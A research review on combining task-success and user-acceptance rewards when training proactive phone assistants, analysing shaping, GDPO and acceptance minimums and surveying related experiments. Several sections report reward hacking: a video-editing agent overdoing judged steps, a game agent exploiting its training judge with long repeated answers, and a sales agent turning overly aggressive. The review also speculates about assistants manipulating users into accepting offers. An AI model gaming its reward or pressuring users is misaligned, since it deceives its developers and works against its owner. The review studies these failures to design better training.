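Researchers training agents met this problem long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates it with a simulated bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the rider gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Repeating this forever gives more reward than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

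The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

*F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)*

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it. In a short episode γ can be 1, and the bonus is then the change in potential. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward gets a bonus of 3, a step back gets −3, and the bonuses for going round in a circle add up to 0.

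Over a whole episode, the potential of every state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only the ends remain:

*Total bonus = Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)*

The designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(first state), which the agent can't influence. This shifts the score of every way of behaving by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for language-model agents that work for a fixed number of steps. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse behaviour score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task.

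PARE's acceptance bonus fails this test because two episodes can start and end in the same state but receive different totals, as the apartment episodes with one and three proposals do.

Making the potential equal to the number of acceptances minus rejections so far would not repair the bonus. An acceptance would raise the potential by 1 and a rejection would lower it by 1, just as in PARE. Potentials may depend on the history of an episode in this way, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, but they must still be zero at the end. The last step would therefore cancel the accumulated bonus. With one accepted proposal the assistant would gain 1 and lose 1, and with three it would gain 3 and lose 3. The bonus would no longer reward splitting the task, but it would not reward acceptance either.

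Potential-based shaping can help an assistant learn to complete goals faster, but it can't make the assistant prefer a welcome route to an unwelcome one that succeeds equally often. This is a serious limitation if acceptance matters for its own sake. A developer who wants people to get fewer unwanted offers, even if the assistant completes fewer goals, needs a reward that changes which behaviour is best.

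Shaping is still useful for the success part of the signal. The ideal potential is the agent's expected future reward from its current state, which on PARE would be roughly the chance of fulfilling the goal, though this chance is difficult to estimate. An accepted proposal that raises it from 20% to 60% would earn 0.4, and an accepted but irrelevant one would earn nothing. Three small proposals that together achieve the same as one complete proposal would earn the same total.

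In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure progress directly instead. They train agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where the user states the task and automatic checks determine whether the agent has completed it. They rerun the checks after every turn, and the agent's reward is half the change in the share of checks passed. On the apartment task, the agent might earn a sixth of a point for each of three expensive listings it removes, regardless of how many proposals it needed.

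Crediting progress to particular turns raised a 4-billion-parameter model's completion rate on the standard test tasks to 71.5%, compared with 66.3% for a common training method that used only the final outcome. With 35 billion parameters, the best outcome-only method did practically as well. Adding the final progress to each episode's total, without crediting it to particular turns, brought no consistent gain, so the timing of the reward seems to have mattered more than the partial credit.

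Ma and colleagues depart from the 1999 method by not setting the final potential to zero, so a failed attempt that passes more checks scores higher than one that passes fewer. They show that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged when the task is solvable. But a phone assistant often can't be sure of success, because the owner may refuse, and the credit for partial progress could then favour a plan that reliably gets halfway over one that succeeds slightly more often. Ma and colleagues also count only checks that fail at the start. Removing an affordable apartment by mistake would therefore not reduce the assistant's measured progress, though the assistant could still lose the final reward.

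### Paying for acceptance only after success

A more direct approach is to reward acceptance only if the final state fulfils the goal. The assistant then gains nothing when a user accepts its offer but it fails to complete the task.

The best evidence for this kind of rule comes from mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems correctly and to keep their answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The models learned brevity first because it was easier, and correctness suffered. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. When the researchers rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 53.1% to 57.7% accuracy on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, but the share of its answers that exceeded the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

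For phone assistants, acceptance is probably the easier reward to earn, since the user accepted most proposals from six of PARE's seven assistants, but none of them reached half of the goals. Rewarding acceptance only when the assistant succeeds should therefore shift its effort toward reaching the goals. As with brevity, though, the developer should expect acceptance to fall.

The rule has other costs too:

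- It brings back the lack of feedback that the acceptance reward was meant to fix. Qwen failed in more than 80% of its runs and would earn no acceptance bonus in any of them.
- An observing agent that makes an excellent proposal earns nothing if the executing agent then removes the wrong apartment.
- If the condition also covers the −1 for rejections, an assistant that has no hope of success can make useless offers for free. The charge for a rejection should apply whether or not the goal is reached.
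- Splitting a task still pays when the task succeeds, so the bonus also needs a cap, such as one payment per goal.

### Success with a minimum acceptance rate

A developer can set a minimum acceptance rate instead of giving acceptance a weight in the reward. The assistant then has to reach as many goals as possible while the user accepts at least, say, 70% of its proposals. Acceptances above that level add nothing to the reward.

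Such a minimum can be turned into a reward. If the required rate is *m*, the condition *accepted / proposals ≥ m* is the same as:

*accepted − m × proposals ≥ 0*

Each accepted proposal therefore adds 1 − *m* to the balance, and every other proposal subtracts *m*. With a minimum of 25%, these are the 0.75 and −0.25 in Cursor's example. During training, the developer multiplies the balance by a weight and adds the result to *S*. The weight increases while the acceptance rate is below the minimum and decreases, to zero if necessary, once the rate is high enough. The developer chooses the minimum rate, which is easy to understand, and the training procedure finds the weight.

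The minimum acceptance rate is hard to choose. Among PARE's seven assistants, a minimum of 75% leaves only Claude. A minimum of 65% also admits Gemini 3 Flash, which then ranks first because its success rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, even though it made many more proposals that were not accepted. The right minimum also depends on which model simulates the user. When Claude simulated the user, none of the four assistants tested reached 50% acceptance, so a minimum of 70% would have excluded them all.

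An assistant can also meet a minimum acceptance rate in unhelpful ways. If it is slightly below the minimum, it can split one welcome proposal into three or add an offer that nobody would refuse. An assistant that makes no proposals also satisfies the condition, because its balance is zero, but it then depends on the user to complete the goals.

### Scaling each reward before adding

A reward's actual influence in training often differs from the weight the developer chose for it. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. It adds up the rewards for each attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the totals vary. The method then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses this kind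 of training to turn music into computer programs, points out that the reward with the most variation can dominate the total, even if the developer meant the others to count too.

On PARE, success can vary only between 0 and 1, while the user may accept three proposals in one run and none in the next. Liu and colleagues propose scaling each reward separately within the group before adding them, a method they call GDPO. Here are four invented runs of one scenario:

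| Run | Goal reached | Accepted minus rejected | Result if added first (b = 1) | Result if scaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 3 | +1.16 | +0.89 |
| B | Yes | 1 | +0.39 | +1.30 |
| C | No | 1 | −0.39 | −0.70 |
| D | No | 0 | −1.16 | −1.49 |

If the developer adds the rewards first, training favours run A, in which the user accepted three proposals and the assistant still failed. If the developer scales them first, run B comes out ahead because it was the only one to succeed. (GDPO then rescales all the results in a training batch, which doesn't change their order.)

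Scaling first also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two attempts, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the other +0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO gives it +0.71 for one reward and +1.41 for both. In a test where models learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

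These gains are modest, and GDPO still rewards making more proposals. When all the runs in a group succeed or all fail, only the user's answers decide which run training favours, so a run with three small proposals beats a run with one complete proposal. This would happen often, since Claude's four runs all succeeded or all failed in 57% of PARE's scenarios.

Scaling also hides the size of a difference. In a group of two runs, a run with one rejection gets the same negative result as a run with five would, if the other run had none.

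Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show how much a reward loses when it rarely differs between runs. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, with a chance *p* of being 1, the chance that a group of *G* runs contains both values is:

*1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G*

If an assistant had a 3% chance of success in every scenario, which is about Gemma's average, only 11% of groups of four runs would include both successes and failures. With 16 runs per group, 39% would, but training would need four times as many runs for each scenario.

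Zheng and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the rarer signal. The weight is the square root of the ratio of the two signals' frequencies, up to a maximum. If acceptance differed in 80% of groups and success in 20%, success would count double. In their tool-calling test, models learned the required format in 14 or 15 training steps, compared with 19 under GDPO, but their final accuracy was similar. The correction would probably be most useful for small phone assistants, which rarely succeed.

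*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) rightly objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting aims can still interfere with each other. Scaling makes the two rewards comparable in size, but that doesn't mean they should matter equally to a phone's owner.

### Keeping two scores

A developer can also avoid choosing a single set of weights for success and acceptance by training several versions of an assistant with different weights and plotting the two measures for each. The useful versions are those that no other version beats on both measures. They form a trade-off curve, which shows how many fewer goals the assistant achieves for each gain in acceptance.

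Among PARE's seven assistants, only Claude and Gemini 3 Flash would be on such a curve. Claude beats the other five on both measures, and Gemini is on the curve only because its success rate is 0.1 points higher than Claude's. A weighted sum can rank either Claude or GPT-5 higher, but if acceptance is measured as a rate, Claude beats GPT-5 on both measures and no weight is needed to compare them.

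Training with different weights may not reveal the whole curve. Suppose three possible versions have these results:

| Version (invented figures) | Success | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 38% | 63% |
| C | 30% | 80% |

No version beats another on both measures, but B never ranks first on a weighted sum of the two rates. A ranks first when acceptance has less than half the weight of success, and C ranks first when acceptance has more than half. B would be the best choice for a developer who requires an acceptance rate of at least 60% and wants as many completed goals as possible. Training with a range of minimum acceptance rates would find B.

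The main drawback is computing time, since every point on the curve requires a separate training run. Someone still has to choose which version to put on phones, but they can do so after seeing the trade-offs of each. The curve should also show the number of unaccepted proposals per episode, since this can't be determined from either rate.

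## What happened when agents were trained on mixed rewards

A brief search found no experiment that trained an agent on PARE's own two rewards. The nearest experiments trained agents for text games, coding, video editing, customer service and sales calls. Most combined a reward for the result with a second signal about the process, such as how often the agent bothered the user or how good each step looked. None of these agents offered unrequested help on a phone, so their scores can't predict how well a phone assistant would do. But the experiments do test whether an agent can improve on two such rewards at once, and they show how training can go wrong.

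### Fewer answers and more solved puzzles

In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on three text games from UserRL, an earlier benchmark and training method. In one of them, Function-Gym, the agent has 15 turns to work out a hidden formula that combines four numbers. It can try inputs and see the results, and submit answers for one test case. A program checks each answer, and the game continues after a wrong one. Yao and colleagues count every submitted answer as a demand on the user, who in real life would have to check it.

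An agent whose only reward is for solving the puzzle can keep guessing. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each answer:

*Total = task reward − w × number of answers*

Yao and colleagues tried three values of *w*, and none improved both measures. Penalties could reduce the demands on the user, but they also lowered task performance. Changing *w* changes which compromise the training rewards, but it doesn't teach the agent to find the formula with fewer guesses.

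Their alternative, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), first trained the model to imitate sample games that GPT-4o wrote, in which the player keeps track of its theories, revises them after a failure and plans around the number of turns left. The model then practised with two small penalties, one for submitting two answers without gathering information in between, and one for using up its text allowance on reasoning before it had used its turns.

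These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training method | Right at the first answer | Right by the end | Share of actions that were answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 24.4% | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| BAO without the special examples | 24.4% | 47.4% | 24.8% |
| BAO without the penalties | 33.3% | 71.8% | 37.6% |
| Full BAO | 26.9% | 69.2% | 21.5% |

Full BAO beat UserRL on all three measures, but its lead on first answers is tiny. The percentages imply a test of 78 puzzles, of which BAO solved 21 on the first attempt and UserRL 19. BAO's lead in puzzles solved by the end, 54 to 41, is more convincing, and so is the drop in the number of answers it gave.

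The two middle rows show that only the penalties made the agent submit fewer answers. The improvement in solving puzzles was large and came only from the examples.

The penalty for consecutive answers was only 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It probably still mattered because the training used GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. When all eight attempts at a puzzle failed, even a tiny penalty determined which attempts the training favoured.

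The results give some support to Nathani and colleagues' hope that training can bring small models closer to large ones. GPT-5 solved 74.4% of these puzzles without special training, only slightly more than the trained 4-billion-parameter model. An untrained model twice that size solved 5.1%. However, the small model was trained only on this game, and a phone assistant must handle far more varied situations.

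### A simple sum that worked

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on the sum of three rewards, and it improved on all three. The agent received vague requests and could ask the user questions. In the coding task, it had to find the functions that needed changing, given descriptions of software problems that a language model had shortened from about 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano played a user who knew the full description.

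The paper uses "proactivity" to mean asking questions that are easy to answer, not offering unrequested help. The agent earned 0.05 if the full description contained the answers to all its questions. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would have required extra work from the user, such as reading the code. A third reward covered the user's preferences, such as being asked only one question at a time.

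| Rewards used in training | Functions found (F1) | Sessions with low user effort | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Task and user effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Adding the two user-centred rewards lowered task performance by only half a point. Training on the task alone hardly changed user effort, but it made the agent worse at following preferences. A phone assistant trained only to complete goals might similarly lose good behaviours that its reward doesn't measure.

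The sum probably worked because Sun and colleagues penalized only questions that the user couldn't easily answer. Yao and colleagues tested a simple penalty that applied to every answer, including those that gave the agent useful information.

Even so, penalties alone made the agent ask too few questions. In a preliminary test without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 2.39 were good. Penalties reduced this to 0.81 questions, of which 0.72 were good, a loss of more than two thirds of the good questions. Adding the 0.05 bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02. A phone assistant trained only with penalties for bad offers would probably stop making many useful ones too.

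Sun and colleagues limited the total reward to between 0 and 1, so bad questions couldn't lower the score of an attempt that failed completely. This reward would therefore not penalize a phone assistant for pestering its owner when it had no chance of success.

### Step rewards that got in the way

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The tasks ranged from choosing shots to producing a "fine cut" with sound and transitions. The outcome reward came from scoring the finished work with a program, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or with both. The step reward came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged each turn. The researchers tested the models on 81 tasks from films not used in training.

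| Training | Overall score | Fine-cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| With step reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| With step reward, weight falling to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight of 0.5, the step reward kept rising late in training while the outcome reward fell. This is reward hacking, or raising a measured score in ways that don't serve its purpose. The judge rewarded careful work such as inspecting the footage, so the agent did more and more of it, until it often reached its limit before delivering an edit.

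The step reward may still have taught the agent to edit well. If the runs that hit a limit scored zero, the others averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.48 when the weight fell to zero. But the runs that finished may have been easier.

Lowering the weight fixed most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept it at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 training updates and reduced it to zero over the next ten. They chose this interval after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a different task would probably need a different schedule.

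The fine cut was an exception, because even the fixed weight beat the outcome reward alone. These runs averaged more than 60 turns and mixed good and bad steps much more than the others, so it was hard to tell from one final score which steps had helped. On the three shorter kinds of task, the outcome reward alone did about as well as the best mixture. PARE's episodes are closer to these shorter tasks, since the better assistants looked things up about 20 times per episode. Step rewards may therefore help less on PARE than one would hope, at least for models that already succeed fairly often.

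A developer shouldn't copy the falling weight unchanged for user acceptance. In video editing, the step reward was only a means to a better trailer, so it doesn't matter if the finished agent ignores it. On a phone, unwanted offers are a harm in themselves. If the whole acceptance reward fell to zero, the assistant could go back to making them for the rest of the training. It would be safer to phase out only the bonus for accepted proposals and keep the penalties for rejections and interruptions.

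### Rewards for timing

In *ProActor*, an agent built on a 14-billion-parameter model follows a conversation, such as one between a loan officer and a client, and marks software actions as ready to carry out. For training, another language model read the whole conversation and noted when each action would be suitable. One reward measured how well the agent's actions matched these notes. Another came from a language model that judged the agent's initiative and timing.

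On the mortgage conversations, the two rewards pulled in opposite directions:

- When the researchers rewarded only agreement, the agent scored 47% for agreement and 2.6% for timing.
- When they used only the judge's reward, it scored 21% for agreement and 8.5% for timing.
- With a mixture in which the judge's weight gradually rose to 0.3, it scored 42% for agreement and 4.0% for timing.

But this conflict didn't appear in customer-service conversations, where the judge's reward alone produced higher agreement (43%) than the reward for agreement did (34%). Whether two rewards conflict evidently depends on the task as well as the rewards.

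The timing score would be a poor guide for phone assistants, because it counts any action taken before its window closes as timely, even one taken far too early. Human annotators in Pei and colleagues' study found early help to be a much more common fault than late help, so training a phone assistant on this score would probably make its main weakness worse.

On the customer-service conversations, the mixed reward raised the timing score from about 17% to 25%, but the share of actions marked as ready without support in the notes also rose, from about 4% to 11%. On the mortgage conversations, the mixture in the list above improved timing without such an increase, so mixing rewards doesn't always have this side effect.

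### Training an agent to get a yes

A developer could also drop the second reward and train only on the user's acceptance. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* comes closest. Its agents make sales calls for a food-delivery company, for example to persuade businesses to pay for a promotion. A simulated customer has hidden concerns and accepts or refuses at the end of the call.

Training on the final answer alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate only from 20.2% to 28.0%. The paper's full method raised it to 46.3%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50.8%. During training, this method compares the model's output with what the same model would produce if given the customer's concerns. It also tracks how each turn changes the customer's willingness to accept, to decide which turns to credit.

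PARE could use the first of these ideas. The assistant can't see the user's goal, but the simulation includes a written description of it. Developers could give that description to a copy of the assistant and use the copy's proposals to train the ordinary one. But the assistant might learn to make proposals based on information it can't have, so developers would have to leave out of the training examples any proposals that the emails and the user's actions don't support.

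More initiative can lower acceptance, even in sales. When the model was trained without the rewards for the customer's reactions, it became what the paper calls "overly aggressive". Language models that judged the conversations rated its proactivity at 3.23 out of 5, slightly above the full method's 3.11, but its acceptance rate was only 38.7%.

Acceptance is a natural reward for a sales agent, whose task is to change the customer's mind, but a phone assistant should usually respect its owner's refusal. An assistant rewarded only for acceptance would be rewarded for talking its owner into things, whether or not they were useful. PARE's success reward gives some protection against this, because persuading the user to accept an irrelevant offer doesn't fulfil the goal.

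### Rewards that disappeared with a new judge

The clearest warning about using a language model's scores as a reward comes from Turtle-Gym, another of the games that Yao and colleagues used. The agent asks questions to discover the twist behind a strange story, and a language model scores its explanation. Qwen3-8B did the scoring during training, and GPT-4o did it in the test.

The agent trained with UserRL learned to submit long answers repeatedly, which could cause the training judge to reveal parts of the solution or reward explanations that didn't meet its criteria. The agent's test reward was only 15.4% of its training reward, compared with 57.5% for the BAO agent. Together with the test scores, these ratios imply that the UserRL agent received about twice as much reward as the BAO agent in training but about half as much in the test, so a developer comparing only training rewards would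 have chosen the wrong agent.

Reward hacking doesn't explain the whole loss, because the test also used a different model to answer the agent's questions, and GPT-4o may be a stricter judge. BAO's 4-billion-parameter model also scored poorly in the test, at 0.11, about the same as an untrained model with 8 billion parameters.

The agent trained by Sun and colleagues coped much better with new simulated users. Replacing GPT-5-Nano with four other models changed its task score by less than two points. One likely reason is that its main reward came from comparing its answer with a known list of functions, which clever wording could not influence.

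People reacted less favourably than the simulated users. The researchers had 33 people with programming experience try three agents on 100 coding tasks. They rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, they thought the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although such questions had been very rare in training. The simulated user evidently underestimated how much work some questions would take to answer. Some participants also complained about generic or excessive questions.

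The sales agents kept their gains when the simulated customer changed. Across six models playing the customer, the full method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate by an average of 15.5 points. This may be because the customer's willingness could rise much only when the agent resolved a concern, so empty persuasion earned little reward. The paper doesn't report whether real customers accepted more often.

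On PARE, clever wording would do little to increase an assistant's success reward, but an assistant could learn phrases that make GPT-5-mini, the simulated user, accept its proposals. Developers could detect this by training with GPT-5-mini as the user and testing with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude accepts fewer proposals from every assistant, so they would need to check whether changing the user lowers the trained assistant's acceptance rate more than an untrained one's.

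### A training run for PARE

The experiments suggest that developers should make the completed goal the main reward and teach the assistant good behaviour through examples before adjusting any weights. For PARE, the most useful examples would probably show an assistant waiting until the user has opened an email, then making one complete proposal. Small penalties for rejections and interruptions could apply throughout training. An extra reward for acceptance could help a weak assistant get started, but the developer should remove it once the assistant succeeds regularly.

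No single experiment tested this whole recipe, and the part about removing the bonus rests mainly on one study of video editing. A fair test would compare at least four versions of the same small model:

1. one trained on success alone
2. one trained on success and PARE's acceptance reward with a fixed weight
3. one trained on success and the charges, with a bonus that fades out
4. one with the same rewards as the third, but trained on the examples first

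PARE's 143 scenarios are too few to split between training and testing. The video-editing study trained on 716 tasks, and the sales study on 10,000 customer profiles. Nathani and colleagues' coding agent could write more scenarios for training, though people would still have to check them, and the original 143 could be kept for testing. The test should also include the episodes suggested earlier, in which the user needs nothing, because an assistant that has learned to collect acceptances would probably still make proposals in them.

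PARE's rewards would be good enough as they are if the second version reached as many goals as the others and made no more unwanted offers, even with a new simulated user. The findings from video editing and Turtle-Gym make that result unlikely.
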